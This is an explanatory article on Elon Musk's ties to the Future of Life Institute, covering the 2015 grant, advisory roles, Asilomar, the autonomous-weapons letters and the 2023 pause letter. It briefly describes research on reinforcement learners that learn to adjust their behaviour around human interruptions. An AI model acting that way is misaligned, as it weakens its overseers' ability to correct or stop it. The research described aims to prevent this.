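# Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute after the 2015 Grant

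## The 2015 grant and Musk's place on the advisory board

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, gave $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit then less than a year old. The money was for research on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence reliable and under human control as it grows more capable. Musk also sat on FLI's advisory board, attended its 2017 conference and signed several of its open letters, including the March 2023 request that AI companies pause their largest training runs. He founded an AI company that same year. The documents from FLI's first years give little evidence that he had a say in running the institute, even though his name often appeared beside FLI's.

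Five people founded FLI: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, Viktoriya Krakovna, then at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then at Boston University. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, with a launch event at MIT. The founders' stated mission was to support "research and initiatives for safeguarding life", according to *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from CSER, a sister centre at Cambridge University. FLI makes research grants, holds conferences, organises open letters, produces films and presses governments and the United Nations to act on dangers from AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone there worked unpaid in 2015. The institute now has more than 35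 full-time staff.

### The gift and how FLI spent it

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Tallinn paid for the whole event. Most were AI researchers from universities and companies, but some were economists, lawyers or ethicists. One of the ethicists, Wendell Wallach of Yale, recalled in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that Musk "showed up" and gave FLI the $10 million.

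The meeting produced two documents, a paper on research priorities and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". FLI announced the gift on 15 January, and Siegel (2015) reposted the announcement the same day in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Musk gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. He had also signed the letter himself, and had been worried about AI before the conference. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

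Applications opened on 22 January. By the end of March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received about 300, requesting a total of about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May, and a panel settled the allocations in late June. On 1 July, FLI named 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million over up to three years.

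The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 of this funding. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why and is the best outside description of how the round worked. Musk's money came with two limits. FLI could spend no more than $6 million of it in this first round, and had to pay it out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. The second limit caused a problem because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. A one-year project would use part of the first year's $2 million and leave a gap in the next two years that other projects were unlikely to fill exactly, so FLI could not have spent the full $6 million if it backed any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction and covered the difference. Some applicants also agreed to spread their projects over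 a longer period.

The winning projects received between $20,000 and $1.5 million. The largest award by far went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy and policy. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, received $342,727 to work on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. One method is to have the system infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for systems that can detect when a situation is unlike anything they have encountered. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, studied what "meaningful human control" over a weapon would require.

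A year and a half later, the grantees had produced more than 40 academic publications, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). One was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong at Oxford and Laurent Orseau at Google DeepMind. It dealt with reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and reward. If people keep interrupting such a program, it may learn to treat the interruptions as part of its task and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Armstrong and Orseau described a way to make the learner disregard the interruptions in its training data.

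Open Philanthropy liked the panel's choices and thought the field had benefited from a formal competition, but it was less happy with how rushed the process was. FLI had told finalists that proposals for around $100,000 stood a much better chance than larger ones. GiveWell's write-up suggests that this may have discouraged some strong applicants and left deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, underrepresented.

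In a second round in 2018, 181 teams applied for $47 million and ten shared $2 million for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Tegmark credited the money to Musk in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) reports that FLI said in July 2015 it would hold back the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme for whichever areas turned out most promising. The 2018 money presumably came from that reserve, in which case the two rounds used about $8 million of Musk's $10 million.

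### The advisory board

FLI listed a group of outside figures as its Scientific Advisory Board, though not all of them were scientists. Early members included Russell, Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees, the geneticist George Church and the actor Morgan Freeman. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who was then president of the main international AI conference, joined in January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the economics of technology, was a member by the end of that year. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists 14 board members as of 2017, including Musk, two Nobel laureates in physics and a second actor, Alan Alda.

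Musk was on the advisory board before FLI announced the gift. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) named him as a member alongside Hawking and Freeman on 12 January 2015, three days before the announcement. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, an undated article from the same days, also lists him. It is less clear whether he joined before any private talk of money, since 12 January falls a week after the conference, and FLI counts Musk's pledge among the conference's results.

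It is also unclear how much earlier Musk joined. FLI's *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014), dated 26 November, called Rees an "advisory board member" and mentioned Musk several times with no title. This is weak evidence that Musk had not yet joined, because the newsletter also gave Hawking no title, and Tegmark later described Hawking as a founding member of the board.

FLI's announcement of the gift named two advisers, Russell and Rossi, but not Musk. The omission may have been innocent, because the passage was about the organisation that would administer the programme, and two respected AI researchers were a better recommendation for that job than the donor.

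FLI's explanations of what an adviser was supposed to do are hard to find. The closest is a welcome note from January 2020, when the astronomer Sandra Faber took the place left by Hawking, who had died in 2018. Kumar (2020), in *December, 2019 Newsletter*, praised Faber's "unique expertise and creative insight" and called them an asset to the institute, but did not mention meetings, votes or duties. The note's headline described Faber as joining the "FLI Board", wording that could easily lead readers to confuse the advisers with the people in charge.

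The activities of individual advisers are easier to follow. Rees gave a talk on existential risk at Harvard. Hawking explained the aims of the AI safety movement at a Google conference and answered questions about AI on Reddit. Russell worked with FLI on a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and helped present it at an AI conference. Brynjolfsson went furthest, starting his own letter on how AI might worsen inequality and putting together a team of economists and business leaders to write it. These advisers were well-known supporters, some of them very active, but none of these activities amounts to governing the institute.

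### Who ran the institute

That job belonged to the board of directors. In its reports for 2015 and 2016, FLI attributed its low overheads to its "unpaid board of directors and volunteers", who did most of the leadership and administration. A copy of FLI's *Our people* page from 22 November 2026 lists only the five founders as directors: Tegmark as chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, Chita-Tegmark as secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna as members. The page no longer lists advisers. Musk is not a director and was not a founder.

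There is no public record of Musk advising FLI on a particular decision. FLI thanks him warmly as a donor in its annual reports for 2015, 2016 and 2018. The 2018 report also lists him among the signatories of FLI's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from its 2017 conference. In none of the three reports does FLI credit him with an idea, a project or a choice. He may still have given advice privately, since a telephone call to Tegmark would not appear in an annual report. But FLI credited Brynjolfsson for his letter, and it had good reason to publicize a contribution from its most famous adviser.

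A donor's influence is most likely to show in the grants. The conditions on the size and timing of Musk's money affected which projects FLI could fund, as the trouble with short projects shows, but Open Philanthropy's account does not make clear whether Musk or FLI set them. Outside experts scored the proposals, and a review panel made the final allocations. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's last meeting, described no part for Musk in either step.

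Other advisers had more at stake in the grant competition than Musk did. Bostrom, Russell and Rossi were all on the advisory board in 2015 and all won grants, which together were worth about $2.1 million, or roughly 30 percent of the round. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of administering the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The field was tiny, and excluding everyone connected to FLI would have ruled out some of the best-qualified applicants. Open Philanthropy judged that the panel had consistently gone by quality, but acknowledged that it was not wholly detached itself, because one of the analysts who took part in its decision was a research associate at the same institute.

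### A second advisory board, at Cambridge

Another group Tallinn co-founded, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, also listed Musk as an adviser. In the week after Musk's MIT talk of October 2014, CSER wrote that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago". That means he joined by about the middle of 2014, at least a few months before the earliest dated evidence of him on FLI's board.

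The two boards overlapped considerably. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Church were all advising CSER in May 2014, according to Moss (2014). When FLI published its open letter in January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) named Musk and Hawking among "our advisors" who had signed. Four days later, CSER (2015) announced the $10 million gift under a headline that called Musk a "CSER advisor". FLI's announcement the same day gave him no such title.

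Bostrom's $1.5 million was for a joint venture between the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER in Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Musk's donation therefore helped pay, through FLI, for work at a centre he also advised. Nothing suggests that he asked for this, and the joint centre was a natural candidate because the competition had a category for policy centres.

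A place on either board seems to have meant mainly that a well-known person was willing to be named in support of the cause, and it could last for years with little visible activity. Copies of the Wikipedia article from March 2022 and May 2023 still list Musk among FLI's advisers, though the article may have been out of date. A March 2026 copy of the profile on FLI's website, *Elon Musk*, is a short biography that does not mention an advisory role. It matches almost word for word the text CSER used to welcome him to Cambridge, and it still calls his car company Tesla Motors, a name the company dropped in 2017.

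## The 2017 Asilomar conference and the letters on autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2018

In January 2017, FLI brought the researchers it was funding with Musk's money to Asilomar, the conference centre on the California coast where biologists had met in 1975 to set limits on genetic research. The researchers held a two-day workshop on their results. A larger private conference followed, and Musk was one of its speakers.

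According to Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), grant winners spoke on 4 and 5 January about how AI systems might learn human values, how to verify that a system will behave as intended, and how to keep it under control. A "red-team" panel that included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, discussed what could go wrong with AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), most of the $2 million that FLI spent in 2017 went to the grant winners. Musk had supplied most of the grant money, so he was probably still the largest source of the money FLI was spending.

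The main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January and had 146 attendees, including Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind, Google co-founder Larry Page, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Musk attended as both a donor to the host and a backer of OpenAI, which he had helped to create in 2015.

FLI published talks only with the speaker's approval, and it discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what. The fullest independent account is the Slate Star Codex blog post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), which describes the event as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. Most sessions dealt with respectable subjects such as automation and jobs, and in the middle FLI scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual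 task). Sceptics could therefore attend, and listen to Musk, without embarrassment.

Musk was one of five sponsors of the event, alongside Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas and a research centre. He was not on the seven-person scientific organising committee or among the nine local organisers. Three of his fellow advisers, Brynjolfsson, Rossi and Russell, sat on the committee.

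### The superintelligence panel

Musk spoke on the afternoon of 7 January, on a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?". Tegmark moderated. The other panellists were Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Tallinn, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the writer Sam Harris and the computer scientist Bart Selman of Cornell.

Tegmark began with quick questions that the panellists could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". According to Metz's New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible. Each panellist said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". The audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* instead reports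 that Musk made the joke in answer to the next question, whether superintelligence would actually happen. Bostrom answered that one "probably", and Harris said yes unless some catastrophe prevented it.

The panelists disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass humans. Musk thought that once an AI matched the most inventive human, it might be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity combined. Several others expected the same step to take years. Selman doubted that there would be a single step, since AI is a collection of different technologies and would pass human ability in some areas well before others. The disagreement matters for safety because people would have almost no chance to notice and correct a mistake if AI advanced as fast as Musk thought it might, but a much better chance if it advanced unevenly, as Selman expected.

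Harris thought the date of superintelligence's arrival mattered less than people assumed. According to Big Think, he argued that people who take comfort in its being 50 or 100 years away assume this is long enough to learn how to build it safely, and that nobody knows whether it is.

The panellists also discussed how to slow development down. According to the loose transcripts in Rufo Guerreschi's blog post *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, Bostrom thought the overall pace was very hard to change. He thought the best hope was that whichever developer finished first would have enough of a lead to go slowly for the last few months. Hassabis wanted the leading developers to agree on safety procedures, and perhaps to spend years verifying their systems. He worried about a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners because safety work did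 not make their systems more capable.

Musk asked what kind of world with superintelligence people would want to live in, and he named two conditions for a good future. The first was a fast direct connection between the brain and computers. He said that phones and computers already made people cyborgs of a sort, with abilities that a US president had lacked 30 years earlier, but that people could get information out of their heads only slowly. A connection to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would tie AI more closely to human will. The second condition was that everyone should have access to AI. He warned that if only a small group had it, its members would become "dictators", according to Big Think.

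The second condition is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's hope for a leader far enough ahead to stop and think, because Musk wanted power spread so widely that nobody could dominate. A single leader might abuse its position, but many equal competitors would find it very difficult to slow down together. From the audience, Brynjolfsson raised the related question of whether AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes and, if so, what could be done to share its benefits.

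Musk also expected governments to regulate AI, although he found regulators a "bit of a buzzkill". He compared AI with cars, aircraft, food and drugs, which governments regulate to protect the public.

Musk repeated the argument about brain connections the following month at a summit in Dubai, where he predicted "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" (Fortune, 2017). He was by then building a company, Neuralink, and planned to sell the technology that was his main personal remedy for the danger of AI. Neuralink, which he presented that spring, was developing tiny devices to link brains to machines. Toh (2017), in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, reported that its first goal was a product for people with severe brain injuries, in about four years.

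### The Asilomar AI Principles

The conference's main product was the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how FLI drew them up. Its staff listed the views they found in existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, then combined those that overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, improved some, added several and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the attendees on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90 percent of attendees.

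Some attendees rolled their eyes during the group discussions, while others became very invested and argued fiercely. Slate Star Codex called most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and described watching brilliant people debate them as funny. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University who took part, was more sympathetic. He told Gizmodo that setting standards was especially hard in a field with "no cohesive identity".

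Most of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are easy to accept, but a few had more bearing on what AI companies did later. The fifth, on racing, reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The twentieth, which FLI cited in its 2023 pause letter, states that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life and that people should plan for it with matching care. The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures" on any AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly. The last states that developers should build superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

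Tegmark wrote in FLI's annual report that the principles, unlike the open letter from Puerto Rico, had "real teeth", meaning that they openly mentioned superintelligence, self-improving AI and existential risk. That was new for a text with so many prominent signatories, but the phrase is odd because the principles include no deadline, penalty or means of checking compliance.

Not everyone who signed the principles fully agreed with them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told FLI that the nineteenth principle, which is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, "bothers me". Weld accepted the literal statement but thought it suggested that superhuman AI was close, which could distract people from nearer problems such as job losses.

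Musk signed the principles. GeekWire named him among more than 800 early supporters and reported that he drew attention to the list on Twitter. It is less clear whether he also helped write it. As an attendee, he could have joined a discussion group and answered the surveys. CSER's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) credits the centre's "researchers and advisers" with helping to develop the list. Musk was a CSER adviser, but so were Russell and Tegmark, who were on the organising committee, so the remark could easily refer to them.

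The principles show little sign of Musk's influence. He had told the panel that a good future needed a direct link between brains and computers, and none of the 23 principles mentions one. He had also said that AI would need government regulators, but the principles contain no such recommendation. His wish for wide access somewhat resembles the principles on sharing AI's benefits, but that view was common at the conference. He most likely endorsed and publicised a document that other people had written.

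### The letters on autonomous weapons

The eighteenth principle opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, as did a campaign that Musk had already joined. In July 2015, six months after his gift, he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The letter gives the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people of a certain description. Its definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person selects.

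The signatories acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the side that owned them, but thought it would also make it easier to start a war. Their main argument was that once a major power began to build autonomous weapons, they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because unlike nuclear weapons they would not require rare materials. The signatories expected the weapons to eventually reach terrorists and dictators, and therefore wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

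Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), announced the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI hosted the text and checked the signatures. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people signed within a day or so, and the total later passed 34,000. Musk was one of thousands of signatories, but Huddleston (2015) opened a news story with his name. Signing committed Musk only to supporting a ban.

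The second letter, in August 2017, was Walsh's project. UNSW's press release *Killer robots* (2017) calls him a key organiser, while FLI wrote in its annual report only that it "supported" him. This time Walsh wanted company founders to sign, because companies had said little about autonomous weapons. Only Clearpath Robotics of Canada had formally called for a ban before. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy signed first, and 116 founders from 26 countries had signed by the time Walsh released the letter in Melbourne. Musk signed as founder of Tesla, SpaceX and OpenAI.

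The founders addressed the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. These countries had agreed to set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons but then postponed its first meeting. The founders welcomed the group, offered it technical advice from their staff and urged governments to find a way to prevent an arms race (Future of Life Institute, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which called outright for a ban. Musk and the other founders did not promise to keep their own companies from working on autonomous weapons.

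Much of the news coverage missed both points. *Tech leaders warn against 'Pandora's box' of robotic weapons* (2017) opens with the statement that Musk "is leading demands for a global ban on killer robots". Musk was one of 116 signatories, and Walsh had organised the letter. But FLI encouraged this emphasis. Its own report, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017), listed Musk first among the signatories and did not distinguish the letter from a call for a ban. Musk's name got the campaign into newspapers that might have ignored a letter from robotics firms, and he received credit for work that was mostly Walsh's.

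FLI could also attract attention without Musk. In November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film made with Russell about swarms of cheap killer drones. The film drew around 60 million views, according to FLI's annual report, which does not mention Musk in connection with it.

The third document was FLI's own pledge, published in July 2018. Its signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to outlaw them. Musk signed it too. The pledge went further than the two letters because signatories also made a commitment about their own conduct. But FLI had no way to enforce it, and a signatory who broke the promise would have risked only embarrassment.

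Governments moved slowly. In December 2016, 123 countries agreed to begin formal talks at the UN, which Walsh believed the 2015 letter had helped to bring about. But in September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum that FLI cosponsored were still calling for treaty negotiations to start.

### Musk as a messenger

By 2018 some people in the technology industry thought Musk was a poor advocate for AI safety. Metz put the section of his article on Asilomar under the heading "The Imperfect Messenger", and his examples mostly concerned Tesla. At a dinner in November 2014 at the home of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, Musk told LeCun and others that he believed AI was dangerous. A few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Tesla's technology was in use during two fatal crashes, in May 2016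 and March 2018. Musk then criticised journalists for not focusing on the deaths that self-driving cars could prevent, which Metz thought remarkable from someone who kept warning about AI.

These examples show that Musk had a commercial interest in AI and was hiring from the same small group of experts whose work he warned about. That is not really evidence that he contradicted himself, because someone can believe that self-driving cars will save lives and also fear a machine that is smarter than everyone.

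Other critics objected to the warnings themselves. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said that panic could delay benefits such as AI in health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". The reply did not answer Zuckerberg's objection. Neither man would talk to Metz in detail about their disagreement.

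Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had attended the Asilomar conference, said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He thought the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. That was too strong even then, because Russell and Selman, two prominent AI researchers, took the danger seriously, and about 1,200 researchers had signed principles that mention superintelligence by name. But Etzioni had a point about urgency, since a person could sign those principles, as Weld did, and still think other problems should come first.

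Hassabis told Metz that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both too extreme. He thought the threat had not yet arrived but that researchers should prepare for it in the meantime.

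## The March 2023 letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the latest language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, linked Musk's name with the institute's more closely than anything since his gift. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

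The pause would apply only to training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and making them safer and more accurate. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

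The signatories' main reason for seeking a pause was competition among AI labs, which they described as an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They feared a flood of propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and, eventually, machines that might replace people, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They also cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories argued that this point had already come.

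Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter neither defined a model's "power" nor explained how anyone would verify a pause. FLI responded to the first point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers accept the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. FLI conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that companies would use those six months to agree on how to proceed more safely.

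More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the morning of 29 March 2023, according to *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023). FLI's count in a PDF of the letter was 27,565 on 5 May 2023. A copy of the web page from 3 August 2026 shows 31,810, so most signers added their names in the first six weeks.

### Who wrote it and who signed

According to FLI's FAQs, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and with experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". Tegmark also said Musk had no role in drafting it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Both statements come from FLI, which had an obvious interest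 in making them. But they fit Musk's part in the weapons letters and the Asilomar principles, and no one has produced evidence that he wrote or edited any of the letter.

Musk was fourth on FLI's list of prominent signatories, after Bengio, Russell and Selman. All five of FLI's directors signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers at DeepMind. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, although he said he did not agree with everything in the letter. Altman, by then chief executive of OpenAI, did not sign.

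Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to release it, and in the first days people maliciously added false names to the list of signatories. Aguirre told reporters that FLI had independently verified all the top signatories, according to Carrier Management (2023).

Many news reports opened with Musk, as they had for the weapons letters. This time the attention also caused trouble for FLI, because reporters looked into its funders and found that Musk's foundation was one of them.

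### Was FLI "Musk-backed"?

The press had described FLI as Musk-backed before the letter. News.am, retelling a Politico article from the months after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, describes FLI as a lobbying group backed by Musk and calls him its "most prominent patron". It also names Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as backers.

The stronger claim, that Musk was FLI's main funder, spread with the news of the letter. In *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported for Reuters that FLI was "primarily funded" by the Musk Foundation, along with the London group Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. They cited the European Union's transparency register, in which organisations that lobby EU institutions describe their finances, but gave no year or amount. A second Reuters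 story repeated the claim about Musk. Reuters later corrected that story to describe the foundation as "a major, not the primary donor", but the Gulf News version, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, keeps the original wording.

Musk's foundation had given FLI $4 million in 2021, according to a tax filing described in Alexander (2022), *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts Buterin's cryptocurrency gift that same year at $665.8 million, about 67 times Musk's original $10 million and 166 times the foundation's 2021 gift.

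The tax figures InfluenceWatch reproduces confirm the scale of Buterin's gift, but not the exact sum. FLI's total revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021. The 2021 total is lower than the reported value of the gift, perhaps because FLI sold the cryptocurrency for less than it was worth when it arrived. American charities subtract such losses from their reported revenue. Even if Buterin gave only $545.5 million, which is the 2021 total minus Musk's $4 million, his gift was about 55 times the 2015 donation.

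"Musk-backed" was a fair description of FLI in its early years. The institute's revenue from 2014 to 2020 totaled about $13.5 million, and the two grant rounds that Musk appears to have paid for used about $8 million. By 2023 the phrase was misleading, because Musk's foundation had supplied less than 1 percent of FLI's revenue in 2021 and another donor had given the institute enough to operate for years without him.

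The EU register probably suggested that Musk was the main funder because of how FLI reported Buterin's donation. Each entry in the register covers a single closed financial year. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, for example, lists that nonprofit's contributions for 2023 only, including €365,000 from FLI. The entry that Reuters used probably covered 2021, the year of the $4 million gift. Buterin's money also arrived in 2021, so FLI must have left it out or listed it in a way that the reporters did not count. FLI may have treated it as an endowment, a fund to draw on over many years, and listed only the donors who paid for that year's work. Its later entry for 2023 seems to follow this practice. InfluenceWatch reports that the entry showed income of only $624,714, including $600,000 from one individual, with an explanation that Buterin's donation covered the rest of FLI's costs.

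A third record is FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), updated that July. In it, FLI declared no gifts above €20,000 for 2022 and withheld its annual accounts because auditors had not yet checked them. The declaration is compatible with the other records because FLI could fund itself that year with money it already had. By FLI's own account, then, neither Musk nor his foundation made a gift that large in the last full year before the letter.

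Buterin's money is also hard to follow because FLI probably moved most of it to a separate organisation. FLI had assets of $537 million at the end of 2021, according to its tax return, but only $11.8 million a year later, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The separate organisation may be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave FLI about €38.5 million in 2025, nearly all the donations FLI declared for that year in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). FLI says its endowment covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025. If Lightcone holds that endowment, a reader of the German register could see where most of FLI's money came from that year without seeing Buterin's name.

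These records cannot show whether a donor influenced the letter. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" and states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It adds that no other donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who votes as a director. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but the figures show that FLI did not need Musk's money in March 2023, so he could not easily have pressured it by threatening to withdraw funding.

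### Objections from researchers the letter cited

FLI supported the letter's opening claim about "profound risks" with a list of 12 books and papers. Within days, four researchers whose work was on the list criticised the letter. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models.

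Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought FLI had treated questionable ideas as given, in a way that served its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", she said.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed with some of the policy proposals and was glad that FLI had raised the question of machine-made propaganda. But she called its next questions, about machines replacing people and taking control of civilisation, "unhinged AI hype" that helped companies sell their products, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*. Kahn quotes her as saying that the 2021 paper had actually warned about power concentrated in a few hands, systems that reproduce oppression, and damage to the natural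 environment and to the supply of reliable information. She did not think the danger had ever been AI that was "too powerful".

The fourth critic, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper on how the AI of the time could worsen existential risks, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters. Her complaint about the citation is fair, because FLI had listed her paper in support of a sentence about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", but she argued that the danger did not depend on such systems.

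Dori-Hacohen also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda and untruth. She pointed to reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge new fees for access to its data, and she said the change had already affected her laboratory's research on misinformation. She was criticizing Musk's conduct, not the idea of a pause, but her reaction shows that his signature hurt FLI's standing with people who might otherwise have been sympathetic.

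Tegmark replied that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. That does not quite answer Dori-Hacohen, who disputed the sentence itself. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to take unlikely but devastating events seriously.

FLI responded in its FAQs that present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power, were "deeply concerning" and that working on them did not rule out working on larger dangers. It listed policies it had supported, including the EU's AI Act, a proposed EU law on liability for AI, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. FLI's lobbying record partly supports this response. News.am describes FLI staff in Brussels pressing for a wider ban on AI that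 manipulates people's behaviour, a problem that already exists. The critics had a stronger case about the pause itself, because it would have left every existing system in use and done nothing directly about the harms those systems were already causing.

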